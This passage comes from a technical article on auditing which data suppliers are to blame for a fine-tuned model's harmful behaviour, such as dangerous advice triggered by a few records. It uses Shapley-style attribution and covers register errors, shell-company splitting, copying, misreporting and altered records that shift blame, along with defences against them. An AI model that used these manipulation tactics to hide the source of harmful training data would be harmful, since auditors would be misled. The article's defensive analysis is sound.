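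Now suppose A has only 36 records. One of them adds 0.25 and the other 35 add 0.01 each, so A's value is still 0.60. B's records are unchanged. Moving A's strong record to B leaves A with 0.35 and gives B 0.45, so a single transfer reverses the order. The limit is now 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which is less than one transfer.

In the four-record example, b is 1 because the third trigger record raises the utility from 0 to 1. The gap is 1/2 and the limit is 1/4, so there is again no guarantee, and one transfer does reverse the order.

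| Example | Gap | b | Transfers that cannot reverse the order, by the guarantee | Fewest transfers that do | Fewest deletions from A that do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 equal records against 20 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 20 | 21 | 41 |
| One strong record and 35 weak ones against 20 weak ones | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 17 |
| Four trigger records, threshold of three | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |

Deletion can be much less effective than transfer. Deleting A's strong record in the second example leaves A at 0.35, still above B's 0.20, and A falls behind only after 16 more deletions. In the four-record example, deleting A's records never puts B ahead. Deleting one leaves every supplier with one trigger record and an equal share, and deleting both makes the behaviour disappear, so every share is zero.

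In the second example, an auditor can guarantee the order against many more deletions by giving each record its own limit. With a single b of 0.25, gap/b is 1.6, so the guarantee covers only one deletion. But only one of A's records is that strong. The order is safe from k deletions if the k largest limits among A's records add up to less than the gap. One limit of 0.25 and 14 of 0.01 add up to 0.39, so the guarantee now covers 15 deletions. Separate limits don't help with transfers here, because the strong record's limit alone is more than half the gap.

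A ranking can be robust even when its guarantee is weak. Suppose A has 60 trigger records, B and C have 20 each, and the behaviour appears once the pool holds 51. A can produce the behaviour alone and the other two cannot produce it together, so A's share is 1 and theirs are 0. The limit is only 1/2, because b is 1, but moving 29 trigger records from A to B does not put B ahead. From the eleventh transfer to the twenty-ninth, any two suppliers can produce the behaviour together, so all three shares are equal. B overtakes A at the thirtieth, which leaves A and C with 50 trigger records between them, one too few. The limit is so low because b measures the effect of the record that crosses the threshold, although most records in most pools do not cross it.

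### Why very small coalitions matter

The gap formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, however many coalitions have that size. With 15 suppliers, there is one way to choose none of the 13 suppliers other than A and B, and 1,716 ways to choose six of them. Comparing a model trained on A's data alone with one trained on B's data alone therefore counts as much as all 1,716 comparisons in which the same six suppliers' data is added to both sides. A single record is also likely to make the most difference in a small pool.

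Averaging a separate limit for each coalition size shows the effect on the guarantee. Suppose one record can change the utility by up to 0.5 when A or B is alone, which happens in only one of the 8,192 comparisons, but by no more than 0.01 once any other supplier has joined. With 15 suppliers, S can have 14 different sizes, and the average limit is 0.045. Because of that one comparison, the guarantee for a gap of 0.40 covers only four transfers, instead of the 20 it would cover if the limit were 0.01 throughout.

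When the utility is smooth, small coalitions also account for much of the Shapley value. In the approximation by Tamine and colleagues, a dataset's contribution to a coalition is proportional to 1/k, where k is the number of other suppliers in the coalition. With 100 suppliers, coalitions with one to nine other suppliers account for about 55% of the approximate Shapley value.

This makes the treatment of very small coalitions important. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) valued individual records in five datasets, varying the size below which a coalition counts as having no data from zero to a tenth of the dataset. The cutoff has no effect on the finished model, and an analyst could defend many choices, since a usual training method may not work on a handful of records. In a credit dataset, moving from the least to the most favourable cutoff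 raised the median record's payout by about five times the average payout, and some records gained up to 15 times the average. They note that the opendataval software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five records by default, which a user could easily overlook.

This problem is milder for an auditor who treats suppliers as the participants, because one supplier may have thousands of records. She could also use the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition the same weight. With 15 suppliers, this would reduce the weight of the comparison between A alone and B alone from 1/14 to 1/8,192. Diehl and Wilson found that Banzhaf rankings were much more stable than Shapley rankings when they changed the cutoff, but about as unstable when they changed the measure of performance.

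Reducing the weight of small coalitions has a drawback, however. *Beta Shapley* (2021) reports that contributions to small coalitions tend to have more signal relative to noise, and that giving them extra weight improved results in its experiments. Those experiments tested how useful the values were, and a value can be useful for finding bad records but still be sensitive to who owned them.

### Near-ties

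A small gap makes a ranking fragile even when data are plentiful and no record is especially strong. If A had 21 of the equal records in the first example and B had 20, moving one record from A to B would reverse their ranking. Near-ties may also explain some of Si and Pei's small reversing sets.

A study of language model leaderboards gives a real example, although it ranks models rather than suppliers and removes data rather than transferring them. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the fewest votes whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost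 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

The two leading models had taken part in many comparisons, so a shortage of votes doesn't explain the result. Huang and colleagues found that the order of two models was easier to reverse when their scores were closer. On MT-bench, a smaller test, they had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. They suggest that this ranking was more secure because MT-bench used carefully designed questions and expert judges.

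### Worst-case and random errors

The guarantee and the smallest reversing set both assume the most damaging errors. Ordinary mistakes in a register are usually less harmful. In the example with one strong record, suppose five of the 36 records credited to A actually belong to B, and every set of five is equally likely. Correcting the register reverses the order only if the strong record is among the five, which has a probability of 5/36, or about 14%. With 60 equal records against 20, correcting five errors cannot reverse the order.

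Random errors also tend to cancel out. If 5% of the entries for A and B were wrong in the equal-records example, then on average three of A's 60 records would belong to B and one of B's 20 would belong to A. The corrected totals would be 58 for A and 22 for B. More than half of the entries would have to be wrong for B's expected total to exceed A's.

But register errors may not be independent. If someone enters the wrong supplier for a whole file, every record in it is misattributed at once. A supplier who expects to be blamed also has a reason to disguise the origin of its most harmful records, and if it does, the worst case is the relevant one. An auditor can check the provenance of the strongest records first. In the example with one strong record, confirming that record's origin raises the number of transfers needed from one to 21.

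The data can be random too. Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, treat each supplier's dataset as a sample from a larger source and derive the mean and variance of its Shapley value. An auditor who saw a large variance would know that A might have ranked below B if both had supplied different samples, but she could not use it to check whether the register is correct for the samples they did supply.

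### Dropping data from published studies

In statistics, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) asked a closely related question in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*: how few observations would one have to remove from a study to reverse its conclusion? Trying every possible set is impractical. A study with 400 observations has more than a billion possible sets of four, and checking them all at one second each would take over 33 years.

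They use influence functions instead:

1. They estimate how much the result would change if each observation had slightly less weight.
2. They sort the observations by this estimate and select the ones that push the result hardest towards its current conclusion.
3. They remove those observations and run the original analysis again, to check that the conclusion really changes.

One example from Broderick and colleagues is a study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2008, Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply, which gave researchers a randomised comparison. Using survey responses from 23,741 people, the original study estimated that having Medicaid raised the probability that a person reported their health as better than poor by 9.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.8. When Broderick and colleagues removed 155 observations,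 or 0.66%, the estimate fell to −0.3 points. When they removed 219, or 0.94%, it fell to −3.0 points with a standard error of 1.5, a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the estimated effect on business profits from −$4.55 to $0.40 per fortnight. The original estimate had a standard error of $5.88, so the study had not found a clear effect in either direction. Other findings were much more secure, and some held when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

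The Medicaid result is surprising because its standard error is small. Standard errors describe how much an estimate would vary between random samples, and they shrink as the sample grows. The effect of removing the most influential 1% doesn't shrink in the same way. Broderick and colleagues show that such a removal can reverse the sign, to a good approximation, when

$$\frac{|\text{estimate}|}{\text{noise}}\le T$$

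Here the noise is the spread of the observations' influence, scaled so that dividing it by the square root of the sample size gives the standard error. T depends on the fraction of observations removed. For 1%, it is about 0.027 if the influences follow a bell curve, and at most 0.1 whatever their distribution.

In a sample of 10,000, removing a random 1% would typically move the estimate by about 0.001 times the noise, whereas removing the most influential 1% moves it by 0.027 times the noise. A 95% confidence interval extends 0.020 times the noise on either side of the estimate, so a statistically significant estimate can still change sign if the most influential 1% is removed. With a million observations, the interval extends only 0.002 times the noise, but removing the most influential 1% can still move the estimate by 0.027 times the noise, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't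 solve the problem.

This condition resembles gap/(2b), since both compare the size of a result with the strength of the individual records behind it. The gap guarantee can prove that a ranking is safe from a few transfers, but not that it is fragile. Removing a set of observations and repeating the analysis can prove that a finding is fragile, but failing to find a set that overturns it doesn't prove that none exists.

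Influence functions could in principle speed up a search for reversing sets. An auditor would train one model for each pool in the gap formula and estimate the effect of adding or removing each record, instead of training new models for every candidate transfer. This would work best when the utility changes smoothly. In the four-record example, slightly changing any record's weight has no effect in a pool with one trigger record, so the estimates could all be zero even though one transfer reverses the blame.

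### Certified rankings of influence scores

Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, calculate guarantees for a different kind of ranking, which orders individual training records by their estimated influence on a model's prediction for a test case. Around each score they put an interval meant to contain every value the score could take if the training data shifted by up to a chosen distance. If two records' intervals don't overlap, no shift within that distance can reverse their order, and the pair's ranking is certified.

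They first derive these intervals for convex models, such as regularised logistic regression, where training has a single best solution and small changes in the data move it smoothly. They show that, under these conditions, the interval also contains the true effect of leaving a record out, as long as the shift is small enough for a linear approximation to hold.

Neural networks lack this property, because a small change in the data can lead training to a quite different solution. Li and colleagues therefore keep the trained network fixed and use TRAK, a method that estimates influence by comparing the gradients for a training record and a test case. They tested it with a ResNet-18 image network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. When they measured distance in the ordinary way, their intervals were too wide to certify any of the pairs. TRAK scores are extremely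 sensitive to changes in directions where the training data hardly vary, but the ordinary distance counts a step in those directions the same as a step in any other.

Li and colleagues then measured distance relative to how much the training data vary in each direction. This reduced the worst-case sensitivity by a factor of 76, and they certified 68.7% of the pairs. However, the two ways of measuring distance allow different changes to the data, so part of the improvement comes from changing what counts as a small shift. The network was also easier to analyse than most, because they started with one already trained on other images and trained only its last layer, which has 5,130 parameters.

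The intervals are widest for test cases unlike the training data, where attribution is least stable. For the most unusual cases, the algorithm caps one of the terms that set the width. This makes the interval narrower than Li and colleagues' theorem requires, so the guarantee may fail for those cases, although they call the cap conservative. Those cases could matter a great deal in an audit of emergent misalignment, which appears on questions far from the subject of the fine-tuning data.

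The certificate has a more basic limitation in provenance disputes, because certifying the order of two records does not protect against an error about who supplied them. Transferring a record from supplier A to supplier B leaves the full training set unchanged, so every record keeps its influence score. But if the auditor adds up the scores of each supplier's records, the transfer can reverse the order of the suppliers' totals.

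### Larger datasets and more suppliers

More data might be expected to make Shapley rankings more secure. Tamine and colleagues' approximation gives a way to check this for smooth utilities. It estimates supplier i's value as

$$\varphi_i\approx\frac{m_i c_i}{\bar m}\cdot\frac{H_{n-1}}{n}$$

where m<sub>i</sub> is the number of records i has, m̄ is the average number among the other suppliers, and n is the number of suppliers. The signal c<sub>i</sub> measures how far i's typical record pushes the utility, compared with the typical record in the population. H<sub>n−1</sub> is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which grows roughly as fast as log n.

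If every supplier collects ten times as many records of the same kind, m<sub>i</sub>/m̄ and c<sub>i</sub> stay the same, and so do the values and the gap. Each record matters a tenth as much, so it takes about ten times as many transfers to reverse the order, but the reversing set is no larger as a share of A's data. If the example of 60 equal records against 20 becomes 600 against 200, with each record a tenth as strong, B overtakes A after 201 transfers, which is still about a third of A's data.

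Adding suppliers makes the guarantee more conservative. When their number goes from 10 to 100, the factor H<sub>n−1</sub>/n falls from 0.283 to 0.052, and the gap between A and B shrinks to less than a fifth of its former size. But b stays the same, because it covers every pool, including A's or B's data alone. The limit gap/(2b) therefore also falls to less than a fifth, even though the number of transfers needed stays about the same, as noted earlier.

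The smaller gap is also harder to measure. An estimation error that makes no difference with 10 suppliers may be larger than the whole gap with 100. Tamine and colleagues prove that an estimate from randomly sampled join orders becomes accurate relative to the size of the value if the number of orders grows faster than n²/log²n, where n is the number of suppliers. By that standard, going from 10 suppliers to 100 requires about 25 times as many orders. This figure is cautious, and in their simulations the error fell faster than the worst-case analysis predicted.

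The approximation could also put A and B in the wrong order if their values differ by less than its error. That error is of order 1/n, while the value is of order log(n)/n, so the relative error may shrink only as fast as 1/log n. Going from 100 suppliers to 10,000 would then only halve the relative error.

These results assume that the other suppliers are drawn independently from one population, and that the utility depends smoothly on the mix of data in a pool, not the amount. Tamine and colleagues tested the approximation on artificial data built to meet these assumptions, with up to 3,500 suppliers. A behaviour that appears once a pool contains a fixed number of trigger records meets neither condition on the utility. The number of transfers needed for such a behaviour could change abruptly as suppliers join, because a new supplier's few trigger records may be just enough to complete a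 harmful set with B.

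## Can regrouping the same data move the blame?

The blame can depend on how an auditor's register groups the records by supplier. The register could list two subsidiaries of one company as one supplier or as two, and the Shapley shares may differ even though every record is the same.

Most of the shares so far have been *group Shapley values*, which treat each supplier's whole dataset as a single participant. Suppose a harmful behaviour appears if the pool contains either A's data or all of B's data. Either supplier is enough, so each gets a share of 1/2. Now suppose the register lists B's data as two halves, B1 and B2, and the behaviour still needs both when A is absent. Adding A produces the behaviour in four of the six join orders, all except the two in which both halves come before A. A's share rises to 2/3, and B's halves get 1/6 each, or 1/3 in total.

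That example starts from a tie, but regrouping can also reverse a clear ranking. Suppose this behaviour accounts for 60 percentage points of the rate of dangerous advice, and one half of B also contains a few careless records that add 6 points regardless of what else is in the pool. If B is treated as one supplier, A gets 30 points and B gets 36. If B's halves are treated as separate suppliers, A gets 40 points and the halves get 26 in total.

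Splitting can also raise a supplier's total. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which an outcome needs both A's and B's data, so each gets 1/2. If A registers its data as two halves under two names, and the outcome needs all three datasets, each name gets 1/3 and A's total is 2/3.

In the four-record example, where the behaviour needs three of the four trigger records, two regroupings each take a quarter of A's blame away:

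| How the register lists the suppliers | A's total | B's and C's total |
|---|---|---|
| A (two records), B (one), C (one) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A's records under two names, B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A, and B and C as one company | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the second row, each of A's two names has a share of 1/4, the same as B and C. An auditor who didn't know that both names belonged to A would find no leading supplier. In the third row, A's share falls because two other suppliers merge.

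### When splitting raises the total

In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in data markets, where a supplier could collect more money by dividing its data among subsidiaries. They call this tactic a shell company attack. A formula in their proof also explains the examples above.

For any pool S of other suppliers' data, let the overlap between B's halves be the amount by which their separate contributions exceed their joint contribution:

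$$O(S)=\big[U(S\cup B_1)-U(S)\big]+\big[U(S\cup B_2)-U(S)\big]-\big[U(S\cup B_1\cup B_2)-U(S)\big]$$

If A is the only other supplier, splitting B changes B's total by

$$\frac{O(\varnothing)-O(A)}{6}$$

In the first example, neither half does anything alone but together they produce the behaviour, so O(∅) is −1. Once A is present, the halves add nothing, so O(A) is 0. B's total therefore falls by 1/6, from 1/2 to 1/3. In Burnat and Davidson's example, the supplier that splits needs the other supplier's data, so the second term is −1 and the total rises by 1/6. With more suppliers, overlaps count positively in pools containing fewer than half of the other suppliers and negatively in pools containing more than half.

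Splitting therefore raises the total if the halves overlap more in small pools than in large ones. Lee and colleagues give a condition that ensures this on average. They assume that all records come from the same distribution, so that the expected utility of a pool depends only on its size. If g(s) is the expected gain from adding one more record to a pool of s records, the condition is

$$g(s)-g(s+1)>g(s+1)-g(s+2)$$

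Economists call this condition prudence. When extra records bring diminishing returns, prudence means that the gains shrink quickly at first and then more slowly, as on many learning curves.

Suppose the rate of dangerous advice is 0% with no harmful records, 50% with one, 75% with two, 87.5% with three and 93.75% with four. If suppliers A and B have two harmful records each, each gets 46.9 percentage points of the blame. If B registers its two records under separate names, B's total rises to 50 points and A's share falls to 43.75. But each of B's names has only 25 points, so B benefits if nobody connects them, because A then looks like the worst supplier.

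A sharp threshold does not satisfy the condition. If the behaviour appears at the third trigger record, the inequality holds at s = 0 but not at s = 1. Splitting can then raise or lower the total, depending on how many trigger records each supplier has.

### The faithful group Shapley value

Lee and colleagues solve this by calculating a Shapley value for every record and adding up the values of each supplier's records. They call this sum the *faithful group Shapley value*. It does not depend on how the register groups the other records.

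They also prove that no other rule satisfies all five of their axioms. Four adapt Shapley's axioms to groups of records: null player, symmetry, linearity and efficiency. The fifth, faithfulness, requires a group's value to stay the same however the remaining data are divided.

If every record is its own group, the first four axioms are the same as Shapley's, so each record must get its Shapley value. If some records are then combined into a group G while the others stay separate, faithfulness means that the separate records keep their values. Efficiency means that G gets the rest, which is the sum of its own records' values. Faithfulness also means that G keeps this value when the other records form groups too.

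The group Shapley value and the faithful value can rank suppliers very differently. If trigger records replace the seats in Serrano's parliament, the suppliers hold 46, 46, 5, 1, 1 and 1 of them, and the first three share all the blame equally under the group Shapley value. Since the records are interchangeable, each has a Shapley value of 1/100, so the suppliers' faithful values are 0.46, 0.46, 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The supplier of five records drops from joint first to third, far behind the first two. The group value reflects how much a supplier's whole dataset changes what the others can produce, while the faithful value here is proportional to the number of trigger records supplied.

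The faithful value still depends on what counts as a record. In the first example, if A and B each supply one document, each gets 1/2. If the developer splits B's document into two training examples, and the behaviour needs both when A's document is absent, A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. Lee and colleagues' theorem shows that regrouping records doesn't change the value, but it assumes a fixed set of records.

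### Experiments on regrouping

Lee and colleagues tested both values in three settings. In the simplest, they trained a classifier on 200 artificial data points, divided equally between two groups, and measured its accuracy. When they split the second group into two, three and then four parts, the first group's Shapley value fell, although its 100 points never changed. The first group's faithful value stayed almost the same.

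They also used a dataset of 442 diabetes patients to predict how the disease would progress over a year. They grouped the patients in seven ways, using every combination of sex, age and body mass index, which produced between 2 and 18 groups. To compare ages, they added up the values of the groups in each age category. The young, middle-aged and old patients each ranked first under at least one grouping with group Shapley values, but the young patients always ranked first with faithful values. The utility was prediction quality, so the experiment shows that an ordinary choice of categories can change which group gets the most credit, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the result.

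The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it on 30 logo images from each of four brands: Google, Sprite, Vodafone and Starbucks. The utility was the model's likelihood of producing 20 images that had been generated with a prompt such as "A logo by Vodafone". They then split Google's images into groups of 20 and 10, and Sprite's likewise. On the Vodafone prompt, Google and Sprite each received a larger total share than Vodafone, while the faithful shares remained stable.

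This is the closest of the three to an audit of a generative model, since the utility measures what the model produces. But the result comes from a single run, which estimated faithful values from only two samples per term because each sample took nearly 30 hours. The paper argues that starting from an already trained model kept the results stable, but does not test this with repeated runs.

### Transfers can still reverse the faithful value

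Faithfulness protects against regrouping, but not against errors about who supplied a record. If a record moves from A to B, its own value stays the same, because the full training set and the utility of every pool of records are unchanged. A's total falls by the record's value and B's rises by the same amount. After a set T of A's records has moved, the gap is

$$\text{gap after}=\text{gap before}-2\sum_{i\in T}\varphi_i$$

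The smallest reversing set is therefore easy to find once the record values are known. The auditor sorts A's records from highest value to lowest and moves them in that order until twice the sum of the moved records' values exceeds the gap. When suppliers are the participants, she would need the difficult search that Si and Pei studied, because every transfer changes the utilities of the suppliers' coalitions.

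In the four-record example, each record is worth 1/4, so A's faithful value is 1/2 and B's is 1/4. Moving one record from A to B changes the gap by 1/2, from 1/4 to −1/4, so a single register error is still enough to reverse the suppliers' ranking.

The faithful value can even be easier to reverse than the group value. In the earlier case, A has 60 trigger records, B and C have 20 each, and the behaviour needs 51. If suppliers are the participants, B overtakes A at the thirtieth transfer. With faithful values, the gap is 0.40 and each record is worth 0.01, so each transfer narrows the gap by 0.02 and B overtakes A at the twenty-first.

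The same calculation covers protective records, which have negative values because they reduce harm. Reassigning one from B to A lowers A's total and raises B's. An auditor who considers errors in both directions can list A's harmful records and B's protective ones together, sorted by the size of their values, and reassign them from the largest down. A reversing set then always exists, since moving every record on the list leaves A with no harmful records and B with no protective ones.

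This shortcut needs accurate record values. If the estimates are noisy, the records at the top of the list tend to be those with overestimated values, so the set of records needed to reverse the blame may look smaller than it is.

### Copies and paraphrases

If A's record produces the behaviour on its own and B contributes an exact copy, symmetry gives each record 1/2, so A's blame falls by half. This happens with both the faithful value and the group value, because the copy is a new record. Lee and colleagues say it is an open challenge to defend against copying and shell company attacks at the same time. They suggest removing duplicates before calculating values, but the auditor would then have to decide whose copy to keep.

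A supplier can also copy its own data. If A and C can each produce the behaviour alone, they get 1/2 each. If A submits its record under two names, each of the three names gets 1/3, so C's share falls and A's total rises to 2/3. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (2020) that copying never lowers a supplier's total Shapley value when data have diminishing returns and a copy adds nothing to a pool that contains the original. A supplier seeking payment therefore has a reason to copy, but one that expects blame would gain only if the auditor ranked the names separately.

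If two participants merge, their merged Banzhaf value equals the sum of their separate values, so dividing a dataset between two names doesn't change its owner's total. But the other suppliers' values can change, because Banzhaf values need not add up to a fixed amount. In the first example, splitting B leaves B's total at 1/2 and raises A's from 1/2 to 3/4. With the careless records included, A goes from 30 points to 45 while B stays at 36, so the ranking still reverses.

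Another approach uses the order in which the data were created. In *Rethinking Data Value*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) use records of where data came from to place original data before anything derived from them, then measure what each stage adds to the earlier ones. A copy gets no value if it adds nothing to the original. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine ordering rules like these with weights for factors such as trust or risk.

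Both approaches need reliable information about which record came first. If the register wrongly lists B's copy as the original, B gets all the blame and A gets none, whereas the ordinary Shapley value would divide it equally. The choice of weights can also affect the result. In *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) valued a collection of language models using people's preferences between them, and found substantively different values when they changed the balance between two kinds of priority.

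Exact copies are easy to find. A model may learn the same thing from a paraphrase, but software that looks for identical text will miss it.

### Quotient semivalues

Burnat and Davidson argue that the list of participants should not come directly from the register, because people can create new names and copies. They prove that no rule can both give registered names their exact Shapley shares and stop suppliers from raising their totals by using several names. The proof is their example above, in which A's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Exact Shapley shares also cannot stop a supplier from lowering its total blame, as in the first example in this section, where B's fell from 1/2 to 1/3.

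Their alternative is to calculate values for clusters of related data:

1. Use evidence such as matching text, similarity scores, licences or provenance records to decide which pieces of data belong together, and put linked pieces in the same cluster.
2. Replace each cluster with a standard version of its data, for example by keeping one copy of each duplicate.
3. Calculate a semivalue, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value, with the clusters as participants.
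4. Divide each cluster's value among the suppliers whose data are in it.

Burnat and Davidson prove that a supplier cannot change its total by using extra names or copies if two conditions hold. The manipulation must not change the clusters or their standard versions, and the division within each cluster must not depend on how many names a supplier uses. The guarantee therefore covers attempts to lower blame as well as attempts to raise payment.

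If the conditions hold only approximately, the change in the total is at most the sum of the errors from four sources: unequal division within clusters, data that move into new clusters, changes in the values of the remaining clusters, and estimation.

They tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight suppliers and 60 examples each. The numbers below are a supplier's total value after manipulation divided by its honest total, so 1 means no change:

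| Manipulation | Shapley over names | Clusters based on similarity | Clusters based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data split among three names | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies under several names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Checking for similarity worked well against copies but did nothing against a simple split, because the two halves of a dataset need not resemble each other. Records of where each example came from did not help either, because the examples in each half had different origins. Detecting a split requires evidence about the suppliers, such as linked accounts or licences.

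It is also hard to decide how similar two records must be to count as the same. On news articles, Burnat and Davidson's method worked with a similarity threshold of 0.90 or lower but failed with stricter ones. On small photographs, it worked at 0.90 or higher. In the artificial task, a loose threshold of 0.85 put independent suppliers' data in the same clusters, which made splitting more profitable and raised the ratio from 1.60 to 1.84.

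Wrongly merged clusters could be especially damaging in an audit of harmful behaviour. A document that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs and one that warns against it may use almost the same words. If the method put them in one cluster, the supplier of the warning could receive part of the blame for the dangerous advice. Burnat and Davidson's experiments did not test this because they all measured performance.

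The method can be combined with faithful values by calculating a Shapley value for each cluster and adding up the values of each supplier's clusters. This would handle recognised copies and the regrouping of a fixed set of clusters, but it would not correct a register that assigned a cluster to the wrong supplier. Whether two accounts with identical data belong to one supplier or to two independent ones also cannot be determined from the data alone.

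### Misreported data and Truth-Shapley

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without showing one another their data. To calculate Shapley values, the organiser must ask them to train more models on parts of their data and cannot easily check that they use the right parts.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation*, measured how much an organisation could gain by misreporting its data in these extra runs. They split each of three datasets into 11 or 12 blocks, assigned the blocks to three organisations, and gave each organisation the sum of its blocks' Shapley values. Misreporting raised the dishonest organisation's total by 106% to 210%, depending on the kind of federated learning. Shapley values add up to a fixed amount, so the other organisations lost as much as it gained.

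Their alternative, Truth-Shapley, first calculates each organisation's group Shapley value, using only models trained on complete datasets, and then divides that value among the organisation's blocks. Misreporting did not raise the total in any setting. The guarantee assumes that each organisation expects its true, complete dataset to produce the best model, so replacing it in an extra run could only reduce the organisation's own value.

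The incentive is reversed for blame, because an organisation that wants a low share of a harm rate would benefit from using safer data in the extra runs. The assumption does not discourage this. Truth-Shapley also inherits the splitting problem, because each organisation's total is a group Shapley value. Adding up record values prevents gains from splitting but leaves room for misreporting, while Truth-Shapley does the opposite. An auditor who has all the data and trains the models herself can avoid misreporting.

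### Altered records

Even then, a supplier may have altered its records before submitting them. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) measured how much small changes to a supplier's records could raise its payment, which depended on how often those records were among the 100 most influential for each test example. Across several image tasks and one text task, the changes raised the supplier's share to between 185% and 644% of its original size.

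Two of these results used Data Shapley to score images of handwritten digits. The supplier provided about 3% of the training data, and its share rose to 286% of the original in one and 195% in the other. In three other image settings, random changes of a similar size had much less effect, so accidental noise is unlikely to distort the scores as much. Wang and colleagues tested only attempts to gain credit, so their results don't show how easily a supplier could reduce its blame.

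The person who calculates the values can also influence them, even if no supplier changes a record or uses a second name. Diehl and Wilson found that an evaluator could favour a whole demographic group by choosing the utility function, without some members' gains cancelling out others' losses.

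## Does the ranking hold when the training or the test is repeated?

An auditor with a correct register and a fixed list of suppliers may still get a different ranking when she repeats the calculation. Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can behave differently. She also has to choose which questions to ask the models and how to measure harm from their answers, and different choices can put different suppliers first.

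### Different random seeds

Training usually starts from random parameters and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the *seed* fixes both, and training on the same data with a different seed can produce a noticeably different model.

A behaviour might never appear when the pool holds only A's data or only B's, but appear in 60% of training runs when C's data is added to A's and in 40% when it is added to B's. Averaged over many runs, A's Shapley value is 10 percentage points higher than B's. If the auditor trains each pool only once, she will rank B above A 16% of the time and find a tie 48% of the time. With 100 runs of each pool, a reversal is unlikely, because the true difference between the two rates is 20 points and the standard error of the measured difference is about 7.

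Wang and Jia were the first to study this problem in detail. They took 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, gave 10% of them wrong labels, and limited each rule to 50,000 pools of images, counting repeats. They trained five models on each pool, changing only the seed, which gave five versions of every value. For 20 of the images, they measured how well the rankings from different seeds agreed, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, which gives every possible pool the same weight.

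For both leave-one-out and the Shapley value, fewer than 10% of the images ranked in the top half stayed there with all five seeds. Unrelated rankings would give about 6%.

Part of the Banzhaf value's advantage came from how Wang and Jia estimated it. With 2,000 images, 50,000 pools amount to about 25 join orders, so each Shapley value was an average of about 25 marginal contributions. To estimate an image's Banzhaf value, they compared the average accuracy of the pools that contained it with that of the pools that did not, so every pool helped to value every image. If the noise in each model's accuracy is independent and of similar size, this reuse of pools alone makes the noise in a Banzhaf estimate about 30 times smaller than in a Shapley estimate. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their results depend on the estimators, but say they used the best known one for each rule.

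Gradient-based scores have a similar weakness. *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions and two related methods select different records when only the order of the training data changes.

### The safety margin

To compare the rules in theory, Wang and Jia ask how much error in the utilities could reverse a clear ranking. They call A and B *τ-distinguishable* if U(S ∪ {A}) exceeds U(S ∪ {B}) by at least τ on average at every size of coalition S. The *safety margin* is the smallest error that could produce a tie or a reversal in at least one such pair. They measure the error by squaring the mistake in every coalition's utility, adding up the squares and taking the square root. With n participants, the margins are

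$$\text{leave-one-out: }\tau$$

$$\text{Shapley: }\frac{(n-1)\,\tau}{\sqrt{\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}1/\binom{n-2}{s}}}$$

$$\text{Banzhaf: }\tau\,2^{\,n/2-1}$$

With 15 suppliers, these come to τ, 9.5τ and 90.5τ. No semivalue has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value.

Equal weighting wins because it leaves no single comparison worth attacking. Under all three rules, the gap between A and B is a weighted average of the differences U(S ∪ {A}) − U(S ∪ {B}). With a limited amount of squared error, one can do the most damage by concentrating it on the coalitions with the most weight. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on one comparison. The Shapley value gives 1/14 to the comparison between A alone and B alone, while the Banzhaf value gives each of the 8,192 comparisons the same tiny weight. In general, the smallest error that closes a gap of g is

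$$\frac{g}{\sqrt{2\sum_S p_S^2}}$$

where p<sub>S</sub> is the weight of the comparison that involves S. The weights add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, and the margin largest, when they are all equal.

Wang and Jia's proof omits the factor of 2 in this expression, so their three margins are too large by a factor of √2. For leave-one-out, lowering one utility by τ/2 and raising the other by τ/2 is enough for a tie, which is a combined error in the utilities of size τ/√2. The correction is the same for every semivalue, so the Banzhaf value still has the largest margin.

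### Limits of equal weighting

An auditor might know that each utility could be wrong by up to e, rather than knowing a limit on the total squared error. If the measured harm is e too high for every pool with A's data and e too low for every pool with B's, the measured gap is 2e larger than the true one. This holds however a rule distributes its weights, because they add up to 1. An error of half the gap is therefore enough for a tie under any of the three rules, and a larger error can reverse the order.

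Errors of this kind can arise if the auditor uses software to decide which answers are dangerous, and the software mistakes the style of A's documents for danger. Training noise is different, because it pushes some utilities up and others down. The table compares the two cases for 15 suppliers:

| Rule | Typical error in the gap if each utility has an independent random error of 1 point | Error in every utility that is enough to close a gap of 4 points |
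|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.41 points | 2 points |
| Shapley | 0.15 points | 2 points |
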